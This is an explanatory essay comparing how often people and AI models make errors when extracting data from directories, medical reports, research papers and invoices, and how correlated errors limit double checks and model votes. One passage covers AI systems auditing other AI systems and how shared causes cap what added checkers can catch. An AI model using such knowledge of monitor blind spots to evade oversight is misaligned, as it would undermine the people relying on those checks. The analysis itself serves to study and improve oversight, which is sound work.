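In one large transcription project, even a careful comparison left much unknown. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) digitized the 1912 and 1921 editions of a national register of American physicians, which have roughly 140,000 and 150,000 entries. Each entry gives a physician's name, birth year, medical school, graduation year and license year in a few abbreviations. For comparison, they had a manual transcription made by double entry in 2022.

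They tested five workflows. The first used Google's gemini-2.0-flash to read the page images along with text from commercial OCR software. The second used a parser, a fixed set of rules written by AI coding agents, to sort the same OCR text into fields. The third gave that text to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that anyone can download. The fourth used the same model but replaced the commercial OCR with an open-source program, and the fifth combined the results of the first two.

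Precision here is the share of a workflow's records that matched an entry in the manual transcription, and recall is the share of the transcribed entries that the workflow found.

| Workflow | 1912 precision | 1912 recall | 1921 precision | 1921 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Parser | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek, commercial OCR | 97.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
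| DeepSeek, open-source OCR | 96.5% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| Gemini and parser combined | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.3% |

The best single workflow, the parser, therefore reached about 97% on both measures. Records were matched mainly by page and name, so a matched record could still have the wrong year or school.

The layout was often the hardest part. The directory prints each town once, as a heading, and lists its physicians beneath it. If a workflow misreads or misses the heading, it can put every physician below in the wrong town. For 1921, the Gemini workflow agreed with the transcription on 86% to 89% of cities, depending on whether the measure was recall or precision, while the parser reached 95% to 96%. One misread heading above 40 physicians produces 40 wrong fields. An analyst estimating how often a system misreads headings should count this as one error, while someone who needs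 to know how many records are wrong should count 40. Similarly, misreading the currency at the top of a long invoice can make every amount below it wrong.

Dahl and colleagues say their percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the transcription's error rate. If the typists' error rate matched the 0.14% average for double entry in clinical research, nearly all the disagreements would be machine errors. But the typists worked from poorer scans than the machines did, and parts of some pages were illegible. On 1921 pages that the typists had transcribed incompletely, the parser's precision fell to 86.5%, because correct records for physicians they had skipped counted as errors. Dahl and colleagues left these pages out of the main results, but the typists' individual mistakes on the other pages would also count as machine errors.

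The transcription also influenced the machine output. Dahl and colleagues tested candidate rules for cleaning up county names against the transcription, and the one they chose raised agreement on counties in 1921 from about 91% to 97%. Most of that gain may be real, but tuning a system on a reference can also make it reproduce the reference's mistakes. An office should keep the invoices it uses to adjust a prompt separate from those it uses for the final count.

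Manual transcription cost €14.70 a page, while the commercial OCR and Gemini together cost about €0.03. The second figure excludes engineering, review and development, so the real saving was smaller than this roughly 440-fold difference. The study is good evidence that machines can come close to double entry for much less money, but it does not show whether they were more accurate than the typists. Dahl and colleagues plan to check disagreements against the page images to find out.

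They will have to use stored output for the Gemini workflow because Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash on June 1, 2026, more than five months before the paper appeared. An office that tests an AI system should save every output with the model version, or it may be unable to investigate an odd result later.

### Adjudication without knowing the source

Going back to the document to settle disagreements is called adjudication, and it can change the result of a comparison. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with medical students and doctors who had extracted data from German radiology reports. When two human coders agreed, their answer became the reference, and a senior oncologist settled the rest. The study then scored the coders' original answers against a reference made largely from those same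 answers. If two coders made the same mistake, both were marked correct, and a model that read the report correctly was marked wrong.

The best model failed a test of whether it was at most five percentage points less accurate than the coders at identifying how a patient's cancer had responded to treatment. Two senior oncologists then reviewed its 64 disagreements with the reference, without knowing where either answer came from. They overturned the reference in 14 cases, which was enough for the model to pass.

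Hiding the source matters because a reviewer who expects the machine to be wrong may resolve doubtful cases in the clerk's favor, and one who expects the clerk to be wrong may favor the machine. In an office, the reviewer should see the invoice and the competing values, unlabeled and in random order. Formatting can also reveal the source. If the AI system always writes 2026-03-02 and the clerk writes 3/2/26, the reviewer will soon know whose answer is whose, which is another reason to convert everything to one format first.

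Passweg and colleagues reviewed only the answers on which the model and the reference disagreed. The model had been marked wrong on all of these, so the review could raise its score but not lower it. The review also could not find errors that the model shared with the reference. Medical researchers call this selective review discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against it because its estimates are biased. This bias doesn't show that the original verdict was right, because that verdict was also biased.

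A fairer procedure is for the reviewer to check every field on which the clerk and the AI system disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Suppose they agree on 9,850 of the 10,000 fields, and the reviewer finds one error in a sample of 500 of these. That suggests about 20 shared errors among the 9,850, although an estimate based on one error is rough. Shared errors add equally to both counts, so leaving them out would not change which has fewer errors, but it would make both the clerk and the AI system look more accurate than they are.

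### Easy and hard documents

Even a perfect count applies only to the mix of documents in the test. Reliability engineers call the mix that a system meets in real use its operational profile. Once a test has measured the error rate on each kind of document, anyone can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix:

overall error rate = the sum, over all kinds of document, of (share of documents × error rate on that kind)

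In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models that read official web pages and listed a chemical's hazard statements, such as a warning that it is flammable. They counted an answer as a failure unless the whole list was right. On the easy pages, for chemicals with one hazard statement, neither Gemini-2.5-Flash nor the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed. On the hard pages, for chemicals with two or more, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 runs (10.1%) and Qwen in 30 of 70 (42.9%).

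| Mix of pages | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 8.1% | 34.3% |

Qwen fails about four times as often as Gemini on any given mix of easy and hard pages, but a Qwen seller who tested it on mostly easy pages could report nearly the same failure rate as a Gemini seller who used mostly hard ones. The exact rates are uncertain because the runs covered only nine chemicals and all of Gemini's failures came from one of them, but the reweighting method does not depend on those rates.

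The differences between real documents can be just as large. *Automated information extraction from plant specimen labels using OCR and large language models* reports average accuracies of 94% to 98% for labels from three plant collections, but 64.7% for handwritten labels. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) found that models did better on books and reports than on receipts and handwritten documents, and that different models had different strengths. So a buyer cannot assume that the system with the best average will do best on the office's own mail.

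Suppose that 10% of the invoices on the invoice desk are poor scans. The clerk gets 0.9% of fields wrong on clear invoices and 1.9% on poor scans, while the AI system gets 0.2% and 4.2% wrong. These invented rates give the familiar overall figures of 1% and 0.6%. If a new supplier raises the share of poor scans to 30%, the clerk's error rate rises to 1.2% and the AI system's to 1.4%. The AI system makes fewer errors only when poor scans are less than about 23% of invoices.

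The office could also divide the work. If the AI system entered the clear invoices and the clerk entered the poor scans, the original mix would produce about 37 errors, 18 from the AI system and 19 from the clerk. That is well below what either would make alone. The office would have to identify poor scans before anyone entered them, using something visible such as image resolution or handwriting. Tunctürk and colleagues sorted their chemicals by the number of hazard statements in the official record. This works for a test but not for sorting new cases, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer the system has to find.

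## What direct comparisons have found

A fair comparison gives people and AI the same work and scores both against a standard that neither produced. Most of the studies that come close are medical. Many others use the human answers as the standard, so they can't give a human error rate. For example, *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* tested five models on eight items for 5,939 patients and treated the registry's existing records as correct. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* scored GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro against values that two medical students had extracted and a surgical resident had checked.

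### Ultrasound reports

*Who Fails Where?*, from January 2026, compared a clinical research assistant with three language models. Each had to fill in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Of these fields, 157 required a choice from set categories. The models received each report as plain text with a list of the fields, and a program then standardized blanks and category names. An expert sonographer provided the reference answers, which had a second check.

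| | Fields right | Standard deviation between reports | Wrong fields in an average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 98.4% | 2.1 points | 3 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 86.0% | 6.9 points | 26 |
| llama3-8b | 80.5% | 4.6 points | 36 |
| mistral-7b | 78.9% | 4.7 points | 39 |

The best model made nearly nine times as many errors as the assistant, and its accuracy varied three times as much from report to report. On a few reports with unusual formatting or many negative and conditional findings, it got fewer than 65% of the fields right, leaving at least 65 wrong. The study suggests that a smaller model with more predictable errors might sometimes be more practical, but 36 wrong fields in a typical report would still be a lot to correct.

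The assistant and the model made different kinds of error. The assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine but broke data-entry rules, for example by reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not splitting them across three fields. One such slip can make three fields wrong, as many as the assistant got wrong in an average report. The model did best on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), and worst on text (80.0%) and categories (77.3%), where it left things out or used inconsistent terms. A program can catch an unsplit measurement but not a wrong category, which has the same form as a correct one.

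The study slightly overstates its findings when it calls these strengths complementary, because even on dates the model's accuracy was below the assistant's overall 98.4%. The model's accuracy rates by field type are also inconsistent with its overall rate of 86%. Weighted by number of fields, the four rates average about 78%, because most of the fields are categories. They are therefore a better guide to which fields were hard than to how often the model got them wrong.

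Naming the seven most important fields in the prompt raised the best model's accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%, a gain much smaller than the ordinary variation between reports.

The reports could not be sent to an outside service, so all three models were small enough to run on a personal computer with one powerful graphics card. They were well behind the best models of the time. The study tested only one person, so it shows that a careful assistant can beat a small local model, but not how the assistant would have done against a leading one.

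### Radiology reports

Passweg and colleagues tested larger local models on 300 German radiology reports about cancer patients. Their best model, gpt-oss:120b, came out in August 2025 and is six times the size of the best model in the ultrasound study. The human rates are for medical students and doctors working alone, before an oncologist settled their disagreements.

| Task | Human error rate | gpt-oss:120b error rate |
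|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether each part of the body had metastases | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Identifying the original type of tumor | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Classifying the response to treatment | 14.0% | 21.7% |

People did better on all three, though by much less than in the ultrasound study. The gap in missed metastases is larger than the gap in the first row. Of the 2,634 decisions about metastases, 2,441 had the answer "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 92.7% of the time. The published figures imply that the model missed about a quarter of the 193 metastases, while people missed about 9%. The overall rates are so close because the model made fewer false alarms. Similarly, a system that rarely fills in an invoice field can score well on it if the field is usually blank.

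The third row probably exaggerates the human advantage, because the standard came largely from the coders' own answers. Oncologists later overturned 14 answers, and if all 14 changed in the model's favor, its accuracy would rise from 78% to about 83%. The task was also hard for people, since two coders working separately agreed only 76% of the time.

People have less of an advantage when the document is already close to a form. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) used 2,923 scan reports from a German hospital network, all written with one template. Eight radiologists, five of them still in training, transferred 14 fields from each report into a database using drop-down menus. So did 22 models, including four versions of GPT-4 that the researchers ran in May 2025.

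The radiologists got 99.5% of fields right. The median model got 98.8% right, making more than twice as many errors, but the best models matched the radiologists. One of these, Falcon3-10b, was half the size of the best model in the ultrasound study. A small model can therefore be good enough when the fields are few and the wording is nearly fixed.

The median model, however, had a higher F1 score than the radiologists (0.95 versus 0.92), and the best models reached 0.98. Accuracy can look high when most answers are routine, and 69% of these reports recorded no blood clot. The radiologists' lower F1 score suggests that they made a disproportionate share of their errors on less common values. The study can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which measure is used.

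Fink and colleagues got the best result by using fixed rules for every field that matched the template exactly and a model for the rest. This left 0.2% of fields wrong, against 0.5% for the radiologists, and cut the time for the whole set from about 32 hours to one. But the same rules had produced the reference answers for about 98% of the fields, so the combined system could not be marked wrong on those. An audit of 400 such fields found no errors in the reference. With a sample of that size, the reference's true error rate on those fields could still be as high as 0.75%, which is more than the radiologists' error rate.

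### Research papers

The clearest results in AI's favor come from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect figures from many published studies. In *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*, Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues tested three of the most capable models at the end of 2025 on eight papers about two urine tests for bladder cancer. For each test in each paper, the model had to find the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In 5 of the 16 cases, the paper did not establish all four numbers, so the right answer was "not derivable". Each model did the whole set 20 times, and four clinicians did it once each.

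| | Cases fully right | Error rate | Lowest and highest score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 40 of 64 | 37.5% | 8 and 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 313 of 320 | 2.2% | 15 and 16 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 308 of 320 | 3.8% | 14 and 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 301 of 320 | 5.9% | 14 and 16 |

The worst run by any of the three models got as many cases right as the best clinician. That clinician took 145 minutes, while the other clinicians took 28 to 42 minutes and got 8 to 10 cases right. Claude typically took about seven minutes. When the right answer was "not derivable", the clinicians gave a number anyway in 3 of 20 attempts, and the models in 1 of 300.

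The clinicians' 37.5% is the share of cases with at least one wrong number out of four, not an error rate for single values. Nobody checked their work, so it is also not the error rate of a finished review. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) explains that the Cochrane Collaboration, which sets standards for medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. The comparison also used only eight papers, and running a model 20 times on them does not show how it would do on others. Gemini made 13 of its 19 errors on a single case.

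All four clinicians were wrong on two cases that the models almost always got right. They might all have misread the papers, or they might have understood the question differently from the people who prepared the answers. If they understood it differently, clearer instructions would have narrowed the gap. Instructions also mattered for the models. With a longer prompt that included detailed rules, all three models got every case right when the paper gave the numbers, though each had only three attempts.

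A larger test had a similar result. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared otto-SR, a system built on language models, with graduate-level researchers on 4,495 values from 495 studies. Otto-SR got 6.9% of the values wrong, and the researchers got 20.3% wrong. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each answer set the standard by correcting the original reviews' data. In a conference version from May 2026, Cao describes the human process as a traditional two-person workflow, so the researchers' error rate should already reflect some checking. The people who built otto-SR also ran the test.

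The same study compared otto-SR and the researchers on screening papers for inclusion. Across 32,357 papers, otto-SR missed 3.3% of the relevant ones and the researchers missed 18.3%. They wrongly included similar shares of the irrelevant papers (2.1% for otto-SR and 1.9% for the researchers).

People's errors can also survive in published databases. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) compared Starling, an AI system that collects facts about molecules from scientific papers, with four databases compiled by hand. In every database, reviewers confirmed errors in more than 5% of the entries they considered, and in one the rate was more than 19%. Starling's rate was at most 1.8%. But the comparison covered only molecules for which Starling had found at least three values in the literature, so it left out the cases where the system had the least evidence.

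These results may not hold for other papers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, GPT 5.2 matched the reference exactly on 46.5% of values and Gemini 3 Pro on 56.4%. Models of the same generation got at least 94% of cases right on the bladder cancer papers. The study suggests that earlier tests had mostly asked for clearly stated values in predictable documents. It reports no human score, so people might have found the task just as hard.

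Many reviewers would use AI only for a first draft. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared human-only data extraction with extraction by Claude that a person then checked. The comparison took place within six real reviews and covered 9,341 values from 63 studies. The error rate was 9.0% for the AI-assisted process and 11.0% for the human-only process. The AI-assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The most common error in both was omitting a value.

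The two processes gave different answers for 22.8% of the values. Errors could explain at most 20%, and only if the two were never wrong on the same value, so the judges must have accepted two different answers as correct in at least some cases. The Claude versions tested are old, and the newest is 3.5 Sonnet. The 2026 study protocol that describes Cochrane's rule sets out a similar test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials. Its judge will examine only the values on which the two processes differ, so errors common to both will not be counted.

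### Medical coding and office work

Hospitals turn diagnoses into standard codes for billing and statistics, and coders in Taiwan take an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, ran a 13-week randomized trial with ten certified coders at a Taiwanese hospital. The coders worked faster with AI suggestions, and their accuracy did not fall. The trial did not compare the coders with AI working alone, so it can't show which makes fewer errors. The models were also small or of older types.

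None of these studies covers invoices, bookkeeping, insurance claims or the sorting of job descriptions into occupations. The American Medical Directory project comes closest to plain data entry, but its figure of about 97% measures agreement with a transcription whose own error rate is unknown.

Some claims about office work come from GDPval, a broader benchmark in which OpenAI compares AI output with work by people in various professions. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 did at least as well as the human 74.9% of the time. This figure covers the whole benchmark, so it doesn't measure performance on clerical jobs specifically. It is also based on preferences between two pieces of work, so it isn't an error rate.

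Suppose that the clerk's 100 errors and the AI system's 60 at the invoice desk are all on different invoices. A judge who compares the two versions of each invoice will prefer the AI system's on 100 invoices and the clerk's on 60, and will call the other 840 a tie. The AI system therefore does at least as well as the clerk on 94% of invoices, and the clerk does at least as well as the AI system on 90%. Neither percentage shows that the error rates are 1% and 0.6%. When the work is a report or a slide deck, a judge may also prefer the better-looking version and overlook a wrong total in it.

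### The spread and size of errors

Perrett and colleagues argue that even an accurate average hides how much the quality varies and how large the errors are. Their evidence comes from a 2016 contest for statisticians. Each team wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets without seeing them. The organizers knew the true effects. In 2026, Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, OpenAI's programming model, 20 separate times.

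Three of the 20 programs did not run. Another five ran but gave wildly wrong estimates, and two of these had a typical error of more than 100 billion standard deviations. For comparison, statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Eight programs were about as accurate as the middling human entries. Someone who tried only one of those eight would have thought the model nearly as good as an expert. The human entries differed little from one another.

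The task was data analysis, so the study does not measure how often AI makes clerical errors. The comparison was also somewhat harsh on the AI programs, because it set first attempts against finished contest entries. Running the programs once would have exposed the three that failed. Perrett and colleagues reply that people do not reliably catch AI errors in practice, and they point to a law firm that filed invented case citations.

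Their general point does apply to clerical work. Two AI systems could each average 60 wrong fields a week at the invoice desk, with one making between 50 and 70 errors every week and the other making 20 in nine weeks out of ten and 420 in the tenth. The second is better in most weeks, but an office that tested it for only a week would probably not see a bad week, and might not have the staff to deal with one later.

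Studies differ on whether AI or people vary more. In the ultrasound study, the best model varied three times as much as the assistant, but on the bladder cancer papers the clinicians varied far more than repeated runs of any model. The ultrasound study measured variation between documents, while the bladder cancer comparison measured variation between attempts at the same documents. An office needs to measure both kinds.

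The result of a comparison can also depend on the size of the errors counted. In the test by Gartlehner and colleagues, the human-only process made 22% more errors than the AI-assisted one, but only 8% more major errors (2.7% of values against 2.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. For invoices, an office could measure the size of errors in money, so that one misplaced decimal point counts for more than ten amounts each off by a cent.

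### Results by operation

People did better than AI in the two studies that used local models on free-text medical reports, but AI did better in the studies of research papers, including the one that tested the leading commercial models of late 2025. The two groups of studies used different models and different documents, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from each. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so AI should do better if any of these tests were repeated. The factors in the table are ratios of error rates, and an office should not apply them to its own clerks without testing whether they hold there.

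| Operation | Who made fewer errors | By what factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying values from templated reports | About equal for the best models | 1; the median model made 2.4 times as many errors as people | Fink and colleagues: eight radiologists, 22 models |
| Filling in a long form from free text | Person | 8.7 | *Who Fails Where?*: one assistant, small local models |
| Recording whether a finding is present | People | 1.5 | Passweg and colleagues: local models; standard favored people |
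| Classifying an outcome the report may not state clearly | People | 1.6, probably less with a better standard | Passweg and colleagues |
| Finding figures in research papers | AI | 3 | *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*: 4,495 values |
| Finding sets of four related figures in research papers | AI | 6 to 17 | Kravchuk and colleagues: four clinicians, eight papers |
| Finding figures in papers, with a person checking the AI draft | AI and person together | 1.2 | Gartlehner and colleagues: 9,341 values, older models |
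| Screening papers for relevance | AI | 5.5 for missed papers; about equal for wrong inclusions | *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*: 32,357 papers |
| Compiling databases of molecules | AI | At least 2.8 | *Self-Driving Datasets*: only molecules with three or more values |
| Coding diagnoses | Not established for AI alone | – | Dai and colleagues: coders with and without AI help |
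| Transcribing printed directories | Not established | – | Agreement with a transcription of unknown accuracy |
| Entering invoices, bookkeeping, handling claims, coding occupations | Not established | – | None of these studies covers them |

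## When errors coincide: clerks, models and double checks

Suppose five clerks share an invoice desk, and one supplier writes dates in an unusual order, with the day before the month, so that 2026-03-02 means February 3. The supplier sends 50 invoices, and each clerk enters ten. If one clerk misreads the order, ten dates are wrong, but if a single AI model enters all the invoices and misreads it, all 50 may be wrong.

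Comparing averages can hide this difference. Suppose a supplier like this turns up every week, and the model and each of the five clerks have a 20% chance of misreading its dates, independently of one another. (These numbers are invented too.) The model and the five clerks together both average ten wrong dates a week. But the model gets all 50 wrong in one week out of five, while the clerks do so only if all five misread the dates in the same week. The probability of that is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, which is about once in 60 years. The clerks make smaller errors more often. They get at least ten dates wrong in about two weeks out of three, whereas the model gets none wrong in four weeks out of five.

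An office that can correct ten wrong dates before the payment run, but not 50, may therefore prefer the clerks. But the model's 50 identical errors are easier to notice than ten, and one new line in the prompt can prevent them next time, whereas someone has to tell each clerk. The clerks are also safer only if they make their errors independently. If all five learned the job from an instruction sheet that puts the month straight after the year, they will get all 50 dates wrong too.

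Errors are correlated when they coincide more often than independent errors would. In human reliability analysis (HRA), this is called dependence. If one worker repeats an error across many documents, bad weeks contain even more errors. A second worker checking a document won't catch the first worker's error if both make the same one.

### How THERP allows for dependence

In THERP, two steps are independent if the chance of failing at one is the same whether or not the worker has failed at the other. Boring and Gertman distinguish direct from indirect dependence. In direct dependence, the result of one step changes the chance of failing at the next. For example, a clerk who picks the wrong supplier from a list will see the wrong bank account on the next screen. Direct dependence can also lower the chance of failure, as when an alarm after one error makes the worker more careful. In indirect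 dependence, a condition such as stress changes the relationship between the steps, rather than just making everyone more error-prone. Boring and Gertman give the example of operators who start leaving decisions to the shift supervisor when under stress.

THERP has five levels of dependence. Let p be the chance that a checker working independently of the clerk misses an error. The table gives the chance of a miss at each level when p is 10% and, for a much better checker, when p is 1%. ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, uses 10% as its standard chance that a recovery fails.

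| Dependence | Chance of a miss | If p is 10% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The clerk at the invoice desk makes 100 errors a week, so each percentage is also the number of errors left after checking.

Under the three middle formulas, the checker is certain to miss the error in a fixed share of cases (a twentieth, a seventh or a half) and works independently in the rest. A more careful checker therefore helps little when dependence is high. Replacing the 10% checker with the 1% checker removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors at zero dependence, but only a twelfth at high dependence. The office would gain far more by reducing dependence, for example by having the checker enter the amounts without seeing the clerk's.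 Going from high to low dependence cuts the 10% checker's misses from 55 to about 15.

Swain's second radio operator misses 15% of a colleague's errors, almost exactly the rate given by the formula for moderate dependence. If that operator would get the code wrong 0.2% of the time when working alone, the formula gives (1 + 6 × 0.002) ÷ 7, or 14.5%. The match is partly luck, since Swain took the 15% from studies of factory inspectors.

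Choosing the level takes judgement, and a wrong choice can change the answer by a factor of almost four. THERP's levels describe people, so an office that uses one AI model to check another has to measure how often they fail together.

### Shared causes and effective votes

Reliability engineers often express dependence as a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. For example, if a pump and its spare run off the same power cable, a cut cable stops both.

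If two readers each get 1% of fields wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of the fields, or 1 in 10,000. If beta is 0.4, a shared cause makes both wrong on 0.4 × 1% of the fields, or 40 in 10,000. Chance coincidences among their other errors add less than 0.5 in 10,000. When error rates are this low, even a beta of 0.01 would roughly double the number of fields both get wrong, compared with independent errors.

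Adding readers does not help with errors that come from a cause they all share. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that check other AI systems. They show that, however many checkers there are, the chance of all of them missing a fault never falls below the part due to shared causes. With a beta of 0.4, adding a third reader, or even a hundredth, would still leave 40 wrong fields. AI systems might share, for example, a model family, training data, software tools or hosting. Safety engineers use a structured checklist to estimate beta for equipment, and an office could start with a similar list.

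Double entry catches more errors than these figures suggest, because it misses only identical wrong values. If two clerks type 4,312 as 4,321 and 4,132, both are wrong, but the entries don't match, so someone checks the invoice. This works best for amounts, which have so many possible wrong values that random slips rarely match. A tick box has only one wrong value, so two people who both get it wrong always agree. A shared cause, such as a smudged digit, also tends to produce matching errors.

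Votes among AI models work on the same principle. *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026) describes a system in which three models split scanned mathematics reviews into separate documents. If at least two models give the same output, the system accepts it. If all three differ, it uses the output of the model that did best in testing. The vote does worse than the best model alone only when that model is right and the other two make the same mistake.

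The beta factor is awkward when two readers have different error rates, so studies of AI models usually report the correlation between errors, ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for readers A and B with error rates pA and pB:

chance that both are wrong = pA × pB + ρ × √[pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)]

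With error rates of 1% for the clerk and 0.6% for the AI system, both are wrong on 0.6 fields a week if ρ is 0, and on 31 if ρ is 0.4. Those 31 fields are more than half of the AI system's errors. When both readers have the same low error rate, ρ and beta are almost equal.

The correlation also shows how much a panel of readers is worth. If every pair has the same correlation, n readers are worth this many independent ones:

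effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a ρ of 0.4, three readers are worth 1.7 independent ones and nine are worth 2.1. No panel, however large, can be worth more than 1 ÷ ρ, or 2.5. The formula comes from survey sampling, where polling ten members of one household yields less information than polling ten people from different households. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, but not whether the majority is right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can succeed despite substantial correlation if the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer may then win with less than half the votes.

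### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An office that buys its models from different companies may still see them make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Random guessing would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this still holds, better models will make fewer errors, but those errors will be more alike.

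Those questions mostly tested knowledge. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes matched job descriptions, which is closer to office work. They found a correlation of about 0.65 between the models' errors. This is probably an overestimate, because they measured every model's error against the same human rating. If the person rated a resume too harshly, all the models would appear too generous.

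*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 among three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that estimated the chances of 568 events. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though on other questions. Forecasting has little in common with clerical work, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong at once, whereas the right answer to a clerical question is usually on the page.

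A lower correlation between models may not remove many shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using each model's internal activity to determine which claims it accepted. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But pairs from different families both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. Under another method of interpreting the internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

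The formula for joint errors helps explain this result and why it may not apply to invoices. The models in the test were often wrong, so they would have shared many errors even if their errors had been independent. At the invoice desk, independent errors would coincide only 0.6 times a week, and correlation would account for nearly all the other shared errors. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared errors from 28 to 21 a week, as long as the less correlated partner was equally accurate.

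### When a vote helps

A panel of models should beat its average member, but an office could use the best member alone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, making the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the majority scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%.

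Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar gap when they gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that majority voting does not help. An office that did not know which model was best would probably have gained from the vote.

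Some of the errors these models shared came from flaws in the test. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A badly written instruction at the invoice desk would likewise make several good models appear to share a weakness.

Voting also helped less than independence would predict when models wrote computer code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for three programs with voting, and 0.91 for five. The gain was less than half of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible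 gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted number. Like clerical work, coding has definite right answers, but it takes much more reasoning than copying an invoice.

Of these tasks, the closest to clerical work is Tunctürk and colleagues' test of reading hazard statements from official web pages, because the models only had to find the right codes and copy them. On the hard pages, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got all 70 of its runs right, while Gemini sometimes failed and Qwen often did. The researchers then combined the three models' answers by keeping each code that a majority reported, and the result was wrong once in 70 runs. The vote protected against Qwen's errors but did not clearly improve on GPT-5-mini alone.

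The single failure came from the voting procedure. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them left out a code. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the step combining the answers failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. They also found that Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if their errors were independent. But all of Gemini's failures were on one of the seven chemicals on the hard pages, and Qwen's were on three, so the chance of no overlap was 4 in 7. Seven chemicals are too few to show whether the models' errors are related.

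Choosing dissimilar models can help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of dissimilar models with other groups of similar ability. The dissimilar groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the dissimilar groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. An office might accept more unanswered questions in return for fewer wrong answers if a clerk can enter the fields on which the models don't agree.

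### People who make the same mistakes

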